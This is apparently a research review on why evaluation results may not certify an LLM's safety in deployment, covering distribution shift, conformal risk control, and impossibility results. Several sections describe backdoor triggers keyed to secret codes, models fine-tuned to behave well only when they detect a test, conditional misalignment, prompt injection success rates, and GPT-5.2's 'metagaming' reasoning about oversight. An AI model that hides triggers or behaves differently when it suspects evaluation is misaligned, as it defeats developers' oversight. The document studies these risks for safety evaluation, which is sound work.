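When the deployment and evaluation distributions are very different, the number of test prompts needed grows exponentially with the divergence between them. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions, accurate estimates need about e^KL(P_deploy‖P_eval) samples. Divergence accumulates over the length of a prompt. If each of 200 tokens contributes 0.1 nats, the total is 20 nats, and the developer needs about 500 million test prompts. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) adds a related condition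 that the sample must be much larger than the average squared weight, which is about 25 in the example with ten important prompts.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives a guarantee from reweighted results, with an error term that grows in proportion to the largest weight. Capping the weights would reduce this error but would generally bias the estimate. The guarantee also requires the weights to be known, and according to the paper, estimated weights need further analysis.

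### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, allow for errors in the weights. Their framework helps a developer choose a system prompt by placing an upper limit on some measure of harm, and one version covers covariate shift. The developer has graded prompts from one source and ungraded prompts from deployment, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell the two sources apart, and use it to find a range that probably contains the true density ratio of every prompt.
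2. Take the middle of each range as the estimated weight, and let b be an upper limit on all the estimates.
3. Keep each graded prompt with probability equal to its weight divided by b. The prompts that remain are an i.i.d. sample from a distribution close to deployment.
4. Compute an ordinary confidence bound from the remaining prompts.
5. Loosen the bound to allow for the uncertainty in the weights.

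The third step keeps about n/b prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a largest weight of 50, only about 20 would remain. If none of those produced a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 14%, even if the weights were exact.

Zollo and colleagues tested the method on the toxicity of a chatbot's responses. They had 40,000 scored prompts from an Anthropic dataset of ordinary and harmful requests, and 38,961 unscored prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They used about a tenth of the data to train the classifier. They aimed to limit the median toxicity score on the provocative prompts, with a 5% allowance for error in the weights and another 5% for sampling error.

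| Quantity | Median toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Limit that ignores the shift | 0.00078 |
| Limit that allows for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out provocative prompts | 0.00083 |

The measured value exceeded the limit that ignored the shift by only 6%. It was below the corrected limit, but that limit was about 20 times larger than the original. The result also concerns the median, so almost half of the responses could still be extremely toxic. Limiting a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be a much harder test.

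The method needs several assumptions besides covariate shift. The ungraded prompts must be i.i.d. draws from the real deployment distribution, and the two densities must be smooth enough for the classifier to estimate their ratio reliably. The smoothness assumption lets the method avoid Hore and Barber's impossibility theorem. In the experiment, the classifier's only inputs were embeddings, so prompts with similar embeddings must be equally risky in both sources. This might not hold if attackers disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one.

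Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to give a useful bound for an arbitrary shift without deployment data. Before launch, the developer could use traffic from a previous model as a stand-in, but the guarantee would cover only that older traffic. They also note that developers can't sample a truly adversarial distribution in advance, because it wouldn't be adversarial if they could easily anticipate it.

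### Later methods

Later research has clarified how unknown weights limit a guarantee. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study systems that answer some questions and decline others. The goal is to guarantee both that the system answers some minimum share of questions and that few of its answers are wrong. They prove that if the developer knows only that the density ratio is below some constant, no procedure can reliably certify both properties in every case where it should be possible, however much data it has. They restore the guarantee by assuming that prompts fall into categories fixed in advance and that only the proportions of those categories change.

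They tested the procedures on 1,024 simulated settings. The procedure issued a certificate in 583 settings with the exact weights, but in only eight with estimated weights. None of these certificates was wrong. A simpler method that treated the estimates as exact violated its guarantee by a statistically significant margin in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues tried to extend a guarantee from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, their procedure issued no certificate.

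*Certify or Refuse* is a good model for how a certificate should work, but a developer would have to justify the categories. If prompts within a category become riskier after launch, for example because attackers find new wordings, the assumption fails. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) reweights test results to match the mix of prompt profiles in deployment, and similarly assumes that results for a given profile stay the same.

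Other methods adapt as results arrive. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) adjusts a risk threshold after each response, depending on whether the measured risk exceeded it. Over a long run, the share of responses above the threshold stays close to a target for any sequence of prompts. The system can trigger human review whenever the threshold gets too high. The method requires a risk score for every response after launch, and its guarantee does not apply to any particular week.

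Opoku and Banahene also tried giving more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one. Their bound for this version grows with the total variation distance between past and current risk scores. A measurable drift in the prompts bounds that distance, but only up to an unknown constant, so they call the result "not a computable certificate". The similarity weights did not consistently improve on simpler methods that used recent prompts, even in tests designed to favour the weights.

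Adjusting the threshold cannot make up for a model's poor performance on a new task. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), when the data changed gradually, adjustment reduced the number of configurations that missed a 10% error target from 15 of 25 to one. But when the researchers calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, 14 of 16 runs missed the target with or without adjustment. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new material, so they could meet the target only by declining nearly everything.

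Two papers suggest practical approaches that don't require estimating a distance. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends certifying a threshold separately on familiar data and on data chosen to imitate a plausible shift, then using the stricter of the two. This is sensible, but it covers only shifts that the developer thought to imitate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reserves part of the budget for expert labels in each new setting, so that the developer can check whether an automated grader still works there.

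### Large shifts with small effects

All three inequalities describe the worst model for a given pair of distributions, one that fails exactly where deployment prompts are overrepresented. Real models may fail on prompts unrelated to the shift. If every user added "please" to the end of each prompt and no test prompt did, the total variation distance would be 1 and every bound would be vacuous, though the failure rate might not change.

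*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment close to this case. The experiment set a threshold for answering questions, with a target error rate of at most 10%, and then changed the template around each question. The error rate was 7.8% with a more formal template, slightly above its original level, and 20.3% with a template that asked for reasoning. A classifier that read the prompts would easily detect either change, so the distance between the prompts could not have predicted which change would push the error rate above the target.

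*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) bounds the change in error rate by the total variation distance between outcomes. If the model and the checker stay the same, this distance is at most the distance between the problems. It can be far smaller, but a developer needs graded results from deployment to measure it. Williams and colleagues report that the largest forecasting errors in OpenAI's simulated deployments came mainly from the simulated surroundings and less from changes in the conversations.

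The researchers reset the threshold using only a few hundred labelled examples with the reasoning template, and the error rate for that template fell to 6.7%.

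## When can no amount of testing certify deployment?

A score on test prompts applies to deployment prompts only if there is a limit on how much the two differ. Without a known limit, a larger test provably doesn't help.

### Two models, one set of results

Suppose a safe model and an unsafe model respond identically to every prompt the evaluation could contain, but the unsafe one fails on some prompts that occur only in deployment. The two models produce the same test transcripts with the same probabilities, so any rule that issues certificates based on those transcripts must approve both equally often. If the rule approves the unsafe model at most 5% of the time, it also approves the safe one at most 5% of the time. Increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to a trillion doesn't help, and neither does a better grader or statistical method, because the two models' transcripts still have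 the same distribution.

The total variation bound still applies, so a developer who knew that only 2% of deployment prompts were outside the test's reach, and that the rest matched the test, could certify a failure-rate limit slightly above 2%. But the test cannot establish the 2% figure, because it depends on which prompts occur in deployment.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability. A property is identifiable if models that differ in it always produce different distributions of results. Why the models differ doesn't matter. A fragile model that behaves well only on prompts in the usual test format looks the same inside the evaluation as one that behaves well strategically when it recognises a test. As an example, Santos-Grueiro used only ordinary supervised fine-tuning to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model,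 comply fully when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied one.

### Triggers that the test seldom contains

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, extends the argument to prompts that the test could contain but rarely does. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that engineers test mostly in dry weather and a customer then drives in a snowy region. A black-box evaluator observes only the model's outputs. A trigger is a prompt on which the unsafe model behaves differently from the safe one. The result uses four symbols (here δ is not a confidence level):

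- m is the number of test prompts, drawn independently from P_eval.
- ε is the largest probability that a test prompt is a trigger.
- δ is the smallest probability that a deployment prompt is a trigger.
- L is the difference between the unsafe model's failure rates on triggers and on other prompts.

Whatever method the evaluator uses to estimate the deployed failure rate, its average error on at least one of the two models is at least

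(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The proof uses a standard technique, Le Cam's two-point method, which turns an estimation problem into a guess between two possibilities:

1. On a single test prompt, the two models can give different results only if the prompt is a trigger. The total variation distance between their results is therefore at most ε.
2. All m prompts avoid the triggers with probability at least (1 − ε)^m, so the distance between the two full sets of results is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m.
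3. The two deployed failure rates differ by at least δL. Treat any estimate above the midpoint as a guess that the model is unsafe. A wrong guess then means an error of at least δL/2.
4. If each model is equally likely, even the best guess is wrong with probability at least (1 − ε)^m/2. Multiplying this by δL/2 gives the floor.

The table gives the factor (1 − ε)^m for several kinds of trigger.

| How often the test meets a trigger | After 10,000 tests | After 1,000,000 tests |
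|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 prompts | 0.000045 | Almost 0 |
| Once in 100,000 prompts | 0.905 | 0.000045 |
| Once in 10 million prompts | 0.999 | 0.905 |
| Never | 1 | 1 |

Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test prompts and 5% of deployment prompts. The unsafe model fails on every trigger and nothing else, while the safe model never fails. After 10,000 tests, the lower bound on the evaluator's average error across the two models is 1.1 percentage points. A simpler argument roughly doubles this bound. There is about a 90% chance that no trigger appears in the tests, in which case the evaluator must give both models the same estimate. Their true failure rates differ by 5 points, so the two errors add up to at least 5 points. Weighted by the 90% chance, the average error is at least 2.3 points. An evaluator who ran no tests and always answered "2.5%" would be off by 2.5 points, so the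 10,000 tests can reduce the average error by at most about 0.2 points.

After a million test prompts, the floor almost disappears, because the test will have included about ten triggers. Enough testing can therefore find any trigger that has a positive probability of appearing in the test, just as it can find a rare failure within one distribution. In this example, about 300,000 prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. The last row is the only one where no amount of testing is enough, because the test can never contain a trigger. But a developer who sees a clean result doesn't know which row applies.

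Finding a trigger also doesn't reveal how common it will be. One failure in 300,000 test prompts looks negligible unless the developer knows that this kind of prompt is 5,000 times as common in deployment.

### Red teams and secret keys

Srivastava shows that a red team that chooses each prompt in light of earlier responses may have no advantage over random sampling. In the construction, a random function places triggers at random among all possible prompts, so each new prompt has the same chance ε of being a trigger, whatever the red team has learned so far. The average error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

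Scattered triggers are on average as rare in deployment as anywhere else, so the guaranteed error is tiny, about 0.0002 percentage points with the same figures and 10,000 chosen prompts. To make triggers both impossible to find and common in deployment, someone must have information that the red team lacks.

In Srivastava's cryptographic result, the model checks each prompt for a valid code and fails only when it finds one. Someone with a secret key can attach a valid code to every prompt in deployment, but a tester without the key has almost no chance of producing one in any feasible number of attempts. The model could therefore pass every practical test and then fail on every deployed prompt. The proof relies on standard but unproven assumptions about which computations are hard, and it does not hold if testers can run the model's internal check. The result is best read as a theorem about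 sabotage, since someone has to build the check into the model and supply the codes after release.

### Bridge assumptions

An agent's behaviour can depend on a long history of messages, files and tool results. *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu, ICML 2026) applies the two-model argument to such histories. The unsafe agent behaves like the safe one on every history the evaluator can reach, but fails on a set of histories the evaluator can't reach. If the evaluator can instead reach that set with probability ε per episode, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/ε episodes.

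If a bad history comes up once in 100,000 episodes and each episode takes 20 minutes, a 95% chance of encountering it would require 300,000 episodes, or 100,000 hours of agent time. Testers may be unable to reproduce some histories at all, such as those that depend on months of a customer's own files.

Liu concludes that behavioural tests can certify deployment only with a "bridge assumption" that links the histories in the evaluation to those in deployment. Such assumptions include wider support (the evaluation reaches the histories that matter), structural restrictions on the agent, and trusted evidence that doesn't come from behaviour. Without a bridge assumption, the tests are still useful for finding bugs and estimating risk on the distribution they cover.

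### Overlapping environments

Testing works much better when the developer can list the possible deployment environments and they resemble one another. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (ICML 2026) study how many tests it takes to estimate a fixed model's failure rate to within a margin a in every one of N environments. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests is at least of order N/a², about as many as testing each one separately would take.

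When the environments overlap, one test set can be used for all of them. The evaluator draws prompts from a single proposal distribution q and, for each environment p, weights every result by p(x)/q(x), as in importance sampling. They then split the weighted results into blocks, average each block and take the median of those averages. The median limits the effect of a few very large weights, because they are unlikely to distort most of the block averages.

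The cost depends on how large the weights are. The chi-squared divergence measures this as

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x) − 1]²

which is the average squared weight minus 1. The chi-squared radius, V, is the divergence from q to the environment it covers worst, when the evaluator chooses q to make this as small as possible. The method needs on the order of

(1 + V) × log(N/δ) / a²

tests, where δ is once again the probability that the guarantee fails. Suppose there are 50 environments, such as 50 companies using the same assistant. Part of each company's traffic has the same distribution everywhere, and the rest consists of prompts that no other company sends.

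| Share of traffic unique to each company | 1 + V |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 100% | 50 |

Ignoring constants and logarithms, a margin of one percentage point would require about 26,000 tests with 10% unique traffic, compared with 500,000 for companies with nothing in common. The logarithm of N is unavoidable, since Wu and colleagues construct families with V of at most 1 that need on the order of log(N)/a² tests, even if the evaluator chooses each prompt adaptively.

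They also prove that the dependence on V is necessary for natural testing methods, provided that no environment gives some prompts far more weight than the proposal does. This condition excludes cases where V exaggerates the difficulty. For example, suppose one kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of an environment but only one in a billion prompts in the proposal. These prompts can change the environment's failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, but they add at least 250 to the chi-squared divergence. Whether the lower bound holds without the condition is an open question.

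The method can cover infinitely many environments if each is close enough, in total variation distance, to some environment on a finite list. In one example, a prompt consists of k yes-or-no features, each present independently with the same unknown probability. The number of tests needed grows as √k, up to logarithmic factors, although there are 2^k possible prompts.

This result is encouraging for a developer with well-understood customers, but it requires the evaluator to know every environment in advance and be able to generate every kind of prompt in it. The theorem shows how to use overlap between the listed environments and a new deployment efficiently, without guaranteeing that any overlap exists.

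### Rules with no exceptions

Some safety claims concern every possible input, not an average. Wu and colleagues study them using Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that take n yes-or-no inputs. The evaluator tries to estimate, to within M, how many of the 2^n possible inputs make the circuit fail. If it can run only T tests and

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^n / 4

then no method succeeds at least two thirds of the time on every circuit of the allowed size.

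The proof again compares two circuits, one that never fails and one that fails on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. The tests miss the block at least three quarters of the time, and the evaluator then gives the same answer for both circuits. No number is within M of both zero and 2M + 1, so the answer must be wrong for at least one of the circuits. Even a very small circuit can fail on just such a block, because it only has to check whether its input lies between two values.

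For 64-bit inputs, a billion tests cannot reliably give the number of failures to within 2.3 billion, though these failures make up only about one in 4 billion of the possible inputs. In general, with T tests, the hidden block contains at most 1/(4T) of the possible inputs. The theorem is therefore compatible with compression bounds, which can limit a simple model's average failure rate but can't rule out a few exceptions. Exceptions this rare matter if attackers search for them or if they happen to be common in deployment.

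Restricting the class of models can make certification possible. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s in some chosen positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a model computes a parity function, each random test has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong one. The chance that a wrong one passes 20 tests is less than one in a million.

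### Trained models

A language model is neither a parity function nor an arbitrary function. Srivastava says that the worst-case bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The same weights handle every prompt, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in 1,000 varied contexts will probably refuse it in another similar one. Ordinary training also seems unlikely to produce randomly scattered triggers, since the model would have no way to learn their locations from the data.

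However, training can produce context-dependent failures even when nobody plants a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models fine-tuned on data that causes broad misbehaviour, such as insecure code. Researchers mixed this data with examples of a helpful and harmless assistant, or trained on those examples afterwards. The resulting models could pass typical safety evaluations and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the original fine-tuning data. Training on the model's own outputs generally reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

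Even aligned training data can have a similar effect. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning four models on aligned examples made them behave worse, mainly in the domain the examples came from. After training on privacy examples, Llama-3.2-3B misbehaved in 31.2% of privacy tests, compared with 13% after training on safety examples. A general evaluation might easily miss an effect this narrow.

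These models are evidence that the two-model argument has some practical relevance, though they fall well short of its worst case. The researchers found the failures by testing prompts related to the training data. A developer can do the same with little effort by adding test prompts that resemble each kind of fine-tuning data, but this probably wouldn't find triggers that come from unusual text in the much larger pretraining data.

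### Limits on the model or its inputs

A developer could try to certify a model by limiting what kind of function it might be. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, considers this infeasible for large language models, because an outside evaluator often can't learn how the base model was trained. Talwar therefore assumes nothing about the model and allows that it may have trained on the test set. The evaluator then has to distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that has only memorised the test.

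If the evaluator sees only the outputs on the test set, testing can certify deployment only when a fairly small set of inputs makes up most of deployment. Memorisation is then harmless, because users get the memorised answers too. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot, which many people will ask for the price of a monthly pass. The condition can hold for single words. The 10,000 most common words account for nearly 93% of a 4.2-billion-word collection from Reddit. Talwar also cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into 66 tasks, but a model can behave well on one request and badly on another within the same task.

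The evaluator can do more with fresh unlabelled inputs and a known rule that connects the correct answers. Suppose the correct function satisfies f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). The evaluator can then pick a random r and check whether the model's answer for x equals its answer for x + r minus its answer for r. A model that has memorised only the answer for x will usually fail this check. Talwar borrows this technique, called self-correction, from research on program testing. There is no comparable rule for safe behaviour, although a developer can at least check that the model still refuses a request when it is reworded.

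Restricting the inputs is often easier than restricting the model. If a product accepts only requests from a fixed menu, the developer can test every request a user could send. A fixed menu removes much of what makes a chatbot useful, but it could suit a narrow product.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also train a probe on a model's internal activity to detect when the model enters an unsafe state. Srivastava gives a formula for estimating the deployed failure rate this way, but for now the theorem is a weak argument for probes. With a probe that correctly classifies 90% of safe states and 90% of unsafe states, an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence needs about 1.5 million prompts from deployment and as many from the evaluation. A developer with access to deployment prompts could instead grade about 18,000 responses and get the same accuracy from Hoeffding's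 inequality. The proof also treats the failure rate on triggers as an average over the whole evaluation set, even though triggers are assumed to be rare there.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes a more basic limit. The paper represents a model or evaluator by the distinctions it can draw between inputs. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can ignore finer distinctions and imitate a weaker model exactly. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but without its cooperation they can't show that it doesn't draw one. This matters for safety cases that depend on a model being unable to do something dangerous.

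A probe doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can't distinguish between internal states that give the same reading. Adding a monitor helps only if it separates inputs that the existing monitors don't distinguish, so several similar probes may be little better than one.

### Monitoring after release

Software engineers have a standard tool for guarantees that depend on unknown conditions, the assume-guarantee contract, which promises that a component will behave correctly as long as its environment meets stated assumptions. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out that nobody can confirm those assumptions until the environment is fixed, so they add a monitor that checks them while the software runs.

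A safety certificate could similarly guarantee, for example, a maximum failure rate as long as medical questions make up no more than 10% of traffic, and a monitor could raise an alarm when they exceed that share. Assumptions about known categories are fairly easy to check. It is much harder to check that no new and dangerous kind of prompt has appeared, because samples can reveal a difference between two distributions but can't prove that there is none.

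The contract also assumes that the deployed model is the one the developer tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, another 2026 ICML paper, audits the public documentation of 13 providers. None of them fully documented which version it had evaluated, which version it was serving and when a change would require new tests. The paper also reports that behaviour could vary with the language of the prompt and over time, and that DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on where it was accessed. Outsiders can't tell whether a published score applies to the model they are using unless providers supply the missing documentation.

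### Certificates by construction

A developer can sometimes avoid the two-model argument by building a system whose outputs obey a limit for every possible prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for off-topic responses. Their method, VALID, combines a capable language model with a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain. It works as follows:

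1. The main model proposes a response y to the prompt x.
2. The system calculates the probability that each model gives to y. The guide calculates its probability without reading the prompt.
3. If the main model's probability is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, the system returns y. Here N is the number of tokens in y, and k is a threshold chosen by the developer.
4. Otherwise, the system tries again. After T rejected proposals, it declines to answer.

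For every prompt x, the probability that the system returns a particular response y is then at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y)

where G(y) is the guide's probability. The reason is simple. The system can return y only if the main model's probability for it is no more than 2^(kN) × G(y), and it has at most T chances to propose it. An attacker can change the prompt, but not G(y).

Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and a response has 20 tokens. If the response is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 10^−30. If the response is on-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the limit is above 1, so it has no effect.

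Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, using Llama-3-8B as the main model and treating non-medical questions and answers as forbidden. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. The score fell to 66.7% when each forbidden response was limited to a probability of 10^−5, because the system rejected some correct answers. It fell to 47.7% when the limit was 10^−10.

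The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, and there are far too many to list. Emde and colleagues checked a finite set. A billion forbidden responses with a limit of 10^−10 each could have a total probability of 10%. If a developer handles 10 requests per second and wants at most one forbidden response a year, the limits for all forbidden responses must add up to no more than about 3 in a billion.

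A reply can also be on topic but unsafe. The guide might accept dangerous medical advice because the advice uses ordinary medical language. Since the guide ignores the prompt, it can also accept a reply that makes sense only as an answer to a different question. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a good answer to a question about tax reports but a terrible one to a question about showers. They acknowledge that the method probably can't align a model, only prevent it from responding on other subjects.

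*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes combining several models to improve safety. Its algorithm compares the probabilities that the models assign to possible outputs, then either returns an output or abstains. The combined system's risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, and nobody needs to know which models those are. This could make one model with a hidden trigger much less dangerous. But the safe models must overlap in the outputs they are likely to produce, or the system will abstain too often. If all the models share the same trigger, the guarantee gives no protection.

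## How do evaluation prompts differ from deployment prompts in practice?

Most AI products have to accept whatever users send, so a developer can't make the evaluation and deployment distributions match by design, and can only find out how far apart they are by measuring.

The i.i.d. assumption combines two conditions that can fail separately. Dependence between test prompts makes the score less precise than it looks, while a difference between P_eval and P_deploy means the score estimates the wrong quantity. Deployment prompts can also depend on each other, which doesn't invalidate a bound on the average failure rate but may cause failures to cluster.

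| Difference between test and deployment | Independence | Identical distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose prompts because they are hard | Can hold | Fails |
| Prompts look like tests | Can hold | Fails |
| Traffic changes over time | Fails, because one event can prompt many users | Fails |
| The test lacks tools or files | Can hold in the test, but deployed agents share tools | Fails |
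| The model's replies shape its later inputs | Fails between turns | Fails |
| Users and attackers adapt to the model | Fails | Fails |

### Hard prompts

OpenAI builds its Challenging Prompts evaluations from production conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. A random sample of such conversations can still consist of independent draws, but they come from the distribution of prompts that defeated an earlier model. Williams and colleagues report results for GPT-5.4 on these prompts and in production:

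| Harm | Unsafe responses to hard prompts | Unsafe responses per 100,000 in production | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | About 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | About 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | About 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The ratio varies at least twentyfold across harms, so a developer can't estimate production rates by dividing the hard-prompt rates by a single number. The order of the harms is also wrong on the hard prompts. Sexual content was the most common of the four in production but only the third most common on the hard prompts. In the last row, the hard test understates the risk, perhaps because prompts that exposed an old model's weaknesses don't expose those of the new one.

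### Traffic that changes over time

To measure GPT-5.4's behaviour after release, Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. Sampling error is tiny with so many conversations. If a kind of misbehaviour never appeared in the sample, the exact 95% upper limit on its rate would be about four in a million. That limit applies only to those two weeks, because world events, new third-party tools, seasonal habits and changes in which data the company may use can alter the mix of prompts.

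For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. This suggests that drift matters, although OpenAI also updated its system prompts during these periods, so users weren't the only source of change.

Drift also weakens independence. Suppose the distribution of prompts changes each week, perhaps because of an election or a jailbreak that spreads on social media. Conversations within one week might be independent draws from that week's distribution. But a two-week sample contains only two observations for estimating how much weeks differ, however many conversations it includes.

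### Missing tools and files

The same sample left out every conversation with a file attachment because OpenAI's processing system could not handle attachments. The density ratio for prompts with attached documents is therefore infinite. If a model fails only when an attached document contains malicious instructions, testing on this sample can't reveal the failure. The sample also excluded business accounts and requests from other companies' software.

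An agent's input includes the results its tools return, which are hard to reproduce. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses. To check how realistic these were, they showed a judge model the start of a real coding session with two continuations, one real and one simulated.

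With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in only 11.6% of comparisons. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI reports 42.6% for its later simulation of GPT-6 Astra. Even a rate of 50% would show only that this particular judge could not tell the difference.

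Tools can also make deployed conversations depend on each other. If a popular service goes down, thousands of agents may receive the same unexpected error at once. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so one outage could cause failures for many unrelated users.

### Conversations that the model shapes

In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of its later inputs. P_deploy therefore depends on the model, and a developer can't sample from it without running the model. In their main simulations, Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply, after a history written by the previous model.

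A test that uses only clean histories can underestimate a model's failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of replies until its first failure, and on half of its replies after that. The test would find a failure rate of 0.1%, but the average rate over 20-reply conversations would be about 0.57%, nearly six times as high. The error could also go the other way if the test used histories from a previous model that made more mistakes than the new one, since it would then contain too many bad histories.

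Treating a whole conversation as one draw solves the independence problem, because separate users' conversations may be independent even though the turns within them are not. The developer then has to test whole conversations, with something playing the user. OpenAI does this in its evaluations of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where a simulated user reacts to each reply and the grader checks every message from the model. But in preliminary experiments on general ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

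Training can also reduce the effect of earlier mistakes. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam, an open-weight model, on conversations that already contain harmful replies, so it learns to recover and refuse further requests. In the example, this would lower the failure rate after a first mistake.

### Users and attackers who adapt

A split-sample bound assumes that nobody looks at the finished model before choosing the test prompts, but attackers in deployment do. Each attempt builds on the model's last response, so the attempts are not independent. The distribution of prompts also changes with the model, since attackers drop jailbreaks that fail and share those that work.

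Part of this problem is the unit of measurement, since a low failure rate per attempt can mean a much higher rate per attacker. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The security company Gray Swan, using its own collection of 1,810 attacks, estimated that 8.5% of attacks on Astra would succeed within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of attacks differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of repetition.

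OpenAI also uses attacker models that read Astra's answers and change strategy over several turns. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This test comes much closer to a real attack than a fixed list of prompts, especially since OpenAI did not use these attackers in training. But the result depends on how skilled the simulated attackers are, and human attackers will have months to improve after release.

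### How recognisable are the tests?

A test prompt may match a user's request in substance and still differ from it in ways the model can detect. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in July 2026, using transcripts of the model in production and in six groups of evaluations. Two groups tested alignment, one for scheming and the other for cheating on tasks, and four tested capabilities such as mathematics and software engineering. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real traffic or an evaluation.

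This detector flagged between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts in every group of evaluations, but only 5.38% of production transcripts. Because the total variation distance (TV) is at least the difference between a classifier's two rates,

TV ≥ 0.989 − 0.0538 ≈ 0.935

before allowing for sampling error. The detector read the responses as well as the prompts, but this does not inflate the distance. The same model wrote the responses in both settings, and identical inputs would have produced the same distribution of responses. The figure therefore describes the difference in everything the model received, including tool results.

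For these evaluations, the inequality R_deploy ≤ R_eval + TV is practically vacuous, because it can't give an upper limit on deployment risk below 93.5%, even if the model never fails a test. The corresponding KL bound is worse, because these detection rates imply a divergence of at least 2.8 nats in either direction, which puts the bound's square-root term above 1.

In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever this detector classified its transcript as a test and misbehave otherwise. It would misbehave in at most 1.1% of the tests and 94.6% of production conversations.

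Looking only at test transcripts that resemble production does not help much, because there are so few. At a 98.9% detection rate, the detector would mistake about 11 of 1,000 test transcripts for real traffic. If none of the 11 showed a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for that kind of traffic would still be 24%. Even that limit assumes that the 11 are representative of the 94.6% of production that they resemble.

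The distance reflects differences in the kind of task as well as how artificial the tests are. The production sample came from ChatGPT and excluded OpenAI's coding product Codex, whereas several of the evaluations were coding tasks. A detector could separate these evaluations from production simply because few ChatGPT users ask for changes to a large software project. The detector's reasoning referred mainly to formatting, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. Many of the production prompts it mistook for evaluations came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

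Using real conversations removes most of these clues. In the simulated deployments, the flagging rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate, so at most 14%. The distance this detector can establish is therefore at most about 0.09. This is encouraging, although a better detector might find a larger difference.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A large distance between prompts matters only if the model behaves differently on them. Williams and colleagues measured two other signs of awareness by reading GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The table compares these with the detection rates.

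| What the researchers measured | Alignment evaluations | Production |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model identifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model states that its alignment is being tested | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |

OpenAI calls the behaviour in the second row metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose moves. The first row shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests when asked, but not that it considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks. A model may also notice a test and mention it without changing its behaviour.

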